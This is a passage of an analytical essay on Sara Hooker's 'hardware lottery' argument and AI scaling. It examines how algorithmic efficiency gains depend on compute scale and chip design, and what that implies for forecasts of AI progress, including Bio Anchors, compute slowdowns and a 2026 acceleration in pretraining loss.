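Hooker grants that scaling has produced persuasive gains and adds that it suits companies' quarterly planning, since proposing a bigger model is less risky than proposing a new technique. But Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms the older Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores of models with at most 13 billion weights rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. She attributes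 these gains to better data, training on instructions and human preferences, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

These comparisons show that methods and data improved a lot. They don't show that scale stopped helping, because the small models were also newer and trained differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, newer small models should overtake older large ones. A proper test would train a small and a large model with the same methods on the same data.

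The number of weights is also a poor guide to computation. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens uses as much computation as one with 120 billion weights trained on 1 trillion. Distillation also needs a large model to learn from, so some of the small models' success depends on larger ones. Better methods and scale can reinforce each other, since many improvements help more in larger training runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

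Hooker's claim about architecture is harder to dismiss. She argues that each architecture, or overall network design, limits what scaling can achieve. Because networks learn common patterns early, much of the extra size goes into learning rare ones, which is inefficient. She thinks the next big gain in efficiency will probably need an entirely different design.

Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* repeats the comparisons between small and large models and adds that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs particular tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho support this claim in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, where they analyze existing data and find that task performance scaled predictably only 39% of the time. But a model's performance can improve a great deal even when the improvement is unpredictable.

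In the same essay, Hooker recommends using more computation when a model answers a question, along with better synthetic data and better interfaces. The first recommendation still relies on more computation, and it is close to what Sutton calls search when the model explores several possible answers. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) takes a more moderate position, accepting that scale is sometimes useful but objecting that it gets too much attention compared with other research.

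By February 2026 Hooker had a financial stake in the question. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million* that her start-up, Adaption Labs, aims to build smaller models that keep learning as people use them. She told him that most labs would not quadruple the size of their models each year, mainly because of "saturation in the architecture". The company's early ideas include choosing between small add-on models for each question and adjusting how a model selects its words. Both build on existing neural networks and leave the main model's weights unchanged, and Hooker says her cofounder's skill is making GPUs run extremely fast. The company is therefore betting against ever larger models, but hardly against GPUs.

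### How the doubts of 2020 have fared

In the original essay, Hooker raised several doubts about deep learning's future, including diminishing returns from adding weights. She noted that Inception V4, an image-recognition network, had almost twice as many weights as its predecessor (41.1 million against 21.8 million) but raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%.

The network's error rate fell from 21.2% to 20%, or by about 6%. Small gains like this are normal. For language models, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the error measure used in training and finds that it grows as the 1/20th power of computation. Doubling computation therefore raises accuracy by about 3.5%, and doubling accuracy takes roughly a million (2^20) times as much computation. In this sense, returns have always been diminishing. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* proposes a more useful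 definition of "diminishing returns": results worse than the known scaling laws predict.

The doubt about scaling has not held up as a warning that it would soon stop producing gains. Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, thought it premature to declare model scaling dead, and OpenAI's base models improved faster in 2026 than in the years before. Better methods may explain much of that improvement, so it doesn't rule out the saturation Hooker described in February.

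Hooker's comparison of deep networks to "a ladder to the moon" is also out of date. She meant that reaching human-like intelligence with them might be prohibitively expensive. Companies paid the enormous cost, and by late 2026 deep networks had proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Hooker's comparisons with the brain have held up better. The brain runs on about as much power as an electric shaver and learns from far fewer examples than AI does. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap in sample efficiency between AI and humans at a factor of a million and says it has no good explanation. But the remedy it proposes is nearly the opposite of Hooker's. It counts about 100 trillion connections in a human brain and concludes that today's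 networks are far too small for the amount of text they learn from.

Hooker also pointed out that networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new data. Building models that learn continuously was still one of the big challenges in February 2026, according to Kahn, and several new companies besides Hooker's were working on it.

This progress shows that V(A, h₀) is very high, which makes it much harder to argue that deep learning is a dead end. But we can't tell from it whether another method would do better on a machine that suited it.

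The history of machine translation is a reason for caution. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) recalls a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och presented a system trained on more than a trillion words with over a thousand processor cores. It beat earlier systems by a margin that researchers had thought impossible. Like other systems of its time, it used tables of phrases and word sequences, and each equal gain in quality required doubling the data. This approach improved for about a decade and seemed unbeatable until neural networks abruptly replaced it, which Saphra and colleagues attribute partly to new hardware. A researcher in 2005 could therefore have been right to bet on scale and still have chosen the wrong method to scale.

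## What does the hardware lottery change in forecasts of AI progress?

Many forecasters sum up AI progress in one quantity, effective compute: the computation that goes into training, multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, give a typical estimate. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as many dollars, and algorithmic progress makes each operation go about three times as far. The product is

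1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to tenfold growth a year. If that lasted a decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

The third factor is based on a measure called compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a given level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the gain is f(C). For example, a new method that needs a third of the computation has a gain of 3.

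Forecasters usually treat this gain as the same for small and large training runs. The assumption is easy to see in a formula from Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, who write effective compute after t years as

C₀ × (g_i × g_a × g_h)^t,

where g_i, g_a and g_h are the yearly growth factors for investment, algorithms and hardware. A developer whose budget never grows loses g_i but keeps exactly the same g_a.

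The hardware lottery gives two reasons to doubt that these factors are independent. First, if a method's success depends on the chip, progress measured on GPUs includes the work researchers did to make ideas suit GPUs, and a different chip would have produced a different g_a. Second, hardware determines how much computation researchers have, and some methods may need a lot of it before they show any advantage. The gain from a method would then depend on both the amount of computation and the kind of machine, and there would be no single rate of algorithmic progress to multiply by. There is now fairly good evidence that the amount of computation matters, but the effect of the kind of machine is much harder to study.

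### Where the efficiency gains came from

Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They got this figure from a statistical analysis of hundreds of published models, so it doesn't show which inventions were responsible. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those inventions by experiment.

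Gundlach and colleagues first took a small Transformer and replaced individual components with older ones. Most replacements made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Reverting four components one at a time suggested a combined gain of a factor of 3.55, but reverting all four together gave a factor of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T. Swapping single parts therefore exaggerates how much each one improved.

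The team then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older step-by-step design. They trained both at a range of sizes and measured the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. After subtracting the part that no model could remove, they found that the loss fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for Transformers. Setting the two curves equal gives a gain that grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

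Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 3.4 to 29-fold at a loss of 2.5.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and added estimates for changes they had not tested.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with computation? |
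|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352× | Yes |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | Yes |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | Treated as constant |
| Total | about 3,360× | |

The second row concerns how developers divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. Scaling rules from 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in proportion. The 3.7-fold gain depends on developers having followed the 2020 rules and then switched to the 2022 ones, which is unclear for many models.

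The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. The reconstruction falls short of Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. The gap could come from better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces and many small improvements, or from errors in the extrapolation.

Those errors could be large. The biggest Transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. The extrapolation extends to tens of thousands of times the compute of the largest Transformer run, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The finding that two changes dominate is more reliable than the total,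 since it held under these variations.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the dependence on scale may be even stronger. The last row of the table includes a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each piece of text. Forethought cites later estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold gains, both of which grow with computation.

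This contradicts a common view that progress is steady. Genewein and colleagues attribute the efficiency gains mostly to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of what looked like a stream of new ideas was one idea whose benefit grew with compute budgets. The measured rate of progress would then also depend on the architecture used as the baseline. By their estimate, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, while its gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

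### Did the Transformer win a hardware lottery?

Gundlach and colleagues never mention the hardware lottery, so applying their results to it requires inference. Compute-equivalent gain compares methods at equal FLOP, however long the chip takes to do them. By that measure the Transformer still beats the LSTM, and its advantage grows with computation. Hardware fit therefore can't be the only reason Transformers won, even though they keep a GPU busy while an LSTM must finish one step before it starts the next. The unlucky idea in the toy lottery needed half as many operations as the winner, whereas the LSTM seems to need hundreds of times more than the Transformer.

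The comparison may still be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for good learning rates the same way for both designs, but they took most other LSTM settings from a 2017 paper, whereas their Transformer benefited from years of refinement by the whole field. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs and accept that a thorough search might shrink the gap or even change the exponent. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, a simple training algorithm, was inherently worse for Transformers, until the right settings nearly closed the gap.

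Part of the 352-fold gain is a result of the hardware lottery if researchers stopped improving LSTMs because LSTMs ran slowly on GPUs, but not if they stopped because Transformers were already giving better results. Both reasons probably played a role. A better test would put the same research effort into a modernised design such as xLSTM at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues left xLSTM out because they wanted a baseline from before the Transformer.

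Their results also suggest another way a method can lose the hardware lottery. A method that improves faster with scale can look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Poor hardware fit makes this worse, because the same money then buys fewer FLOP.

On the other hand, growing budgets should eventually reveal a method whose advantage grows with compute. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a terrible implementation would then clearly beat an LSTM, because it might be 100 times better instead of 1,000. Growing budgets would not help reveal a method that is better only by a constant factor of two, so a tenfold hardware handicap could hide it for good.

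### Gains that a FLOP count misses

Measuring progress in FLOP filters out much of the hardware's influence, but it also leaves out some real progress. FlashAttention, for example, calculates a Transformer's attention in blocks that fit in the GPU's fast memory, so the chip spends less time moving intermediate results to and from slow memory. As Gundlach and colleagues point out, this saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, although a company that adopts it can train more on the same chips. A new kernel that raises utilisation from 25% to 50% has the same effect on a training budget as doubling the number of GPUs.

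Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, does count FlashAttention. He and his colleagues tested several improvements on a model with 165 million weights and found that FlashAttention and two others together gave a gain of about 3.5. This figure presumably partly reflects running time, since FlashAttention alone doesn't lower the loss for a given number of FLOP. Estimates of "algorithmic progress" can thus disagree partly because they classify the same improvement differently.

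Josephson also describes multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. In 2019 researchers tested it mainly on small models, where its benefits weren't obvious because memory was not much of a problem. It became an important optimisation once models outgrew the memory of their chips. Josephson still puts its training gain at a factor of 1, meaning no improvement. Its value came almost entirely from a hardware constraint, so a forecast based on loss per FLOP would leave that value out.

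DeepSeek's V3 model suggests that hardware limits can also direct research. Export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips, and it combined a memory-saving form of attention, a mixture-of-experts design and low-precision arithmetic. According to Josephson, the final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. This fits the middle reading of Hooker's essay, that hardware affects what researchers explore. But the chip shortage led to efficient methods that companies with plenty of chips could also use.

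### Why a famous forecast came out too late

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* shows how much the algorithmic factor matters. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that matches humans, partly by comparison with the brain. She then forecast when effective compute would reach that level, with her estimate centred on the 2050s.

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traced most of the error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but according to later data it improved by 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the newer numbers, an updated version of her model gives a date of about 2030.

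Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the image network of 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. She lowered that rate because she expected slower progress on a broader task. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to AlexNet's performance having become an easy target, since efficiency improves faster on hard ones. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest a related explanation. If gains grow with scale, a test at AlexNet's level will underestimate progress at the frontier. By the same reasoning, the corrected rate of 200% a year would be too high if training budgets stopped growing.

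Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had a more basic objection to Cotra's method. He expected a paradigm shift that no adjustment to the rate of algorithmic progress could capture, and he thought it would bring the date forward. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift had happened by 2026. Models that reason at length before answering changed one trend in about 2024, but the scaling laws mostly held.

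The hardware lottery makes Yudkowsky's kind of surprise more plausible but doesn't help predict when it will happen. Forethought explains why scale-dependent methods could move a forecast in either direction. Past progress at a fixed amount of computation was slower than people thought, so future progress without more computation may be slow too. But larger computers may unlock methods that nobody could have recognised before, which makes the past a worse guide. The same reasoning applies to new kinds of chip. Genewein and colleagues mention brain-like and analog hardware as possible parts of a paradigm shift, and consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. A better method that needs its own chip could arrive late, because the chip takes years to develop, and then improve very quickly.

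### What happens if computation slows down?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computation, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments, and experiments need computation. Over time this gives

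growth of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth of experimental computation,

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up research and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. They apply this to the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. If computation grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

OpenAI's projections implied that its computation would grow more slowly from about 2028. With those figures, the forecasting model puts AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, each of which used the same methods throughout. Time horizons rose with computation roughly as the forecasting model predicts, but the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

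Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued past innovations and calculated how many would have been possible under various limits on computation. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that countries under US export controls probably have enough hardware to continue. But he counts every innovation equally. If a single change of architecture accounts for 72% of the gains on a log scale, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the share of innovations possible under a limit is a poor guide to the share of progress possible under it. A method that researchers can discover on a small machine may also need a large one to produce large gains.

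Broader measures of ability don't yet show whether efficiency gains depend on scale. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from benchmark scores that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, twice the usual figure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which developed the method, had too little data to test the effect of scale on those gains.

### Could automated research find what hardware hid?

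The most optimistic forecasts of software progress assume that AI will take over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that AI systems could then become much more capable on existing hardware by finding better architectures and training methods, and that each improvement would speed up the search for the next. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out in their model by assuming that computation limits research and labour does not.

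Josephson thinks automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might struggle to find the next Transformer, because he attributes perhaps 99% of past efficiency gains to methods that help little at small scale. Tom Davidson has replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson grants the point but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of top-end GPUs.

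The hardware lottery somewhat supports the optimists here, although neither Josephson nor Forethought's paper on scale-dependent methods mentions it. Automated researchers could write missing kernels and give neglected designs the years of tuning that LSTMs never received. But ideas that need a new chip would still be delayed until it was built, and scale-dependent methods would still need large experiments.

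### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that bear on this disagreement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well its models predict text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

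One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up the discovery of better methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. The acceleration would then be a delayed effect of hardware and ordinary research, and part of it would be a one-off.

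The loss curve alone doesn't show which of these explanations is right, since loss falls whether a company uses more computation, better methods or better data. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

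Forecasters would need each model's training compute in FLOP to tell how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms. They would also need the chip utilisation, and some idea of how the same methods would run on different hardware, to tell how much came from a better fit between algorithms and chips.
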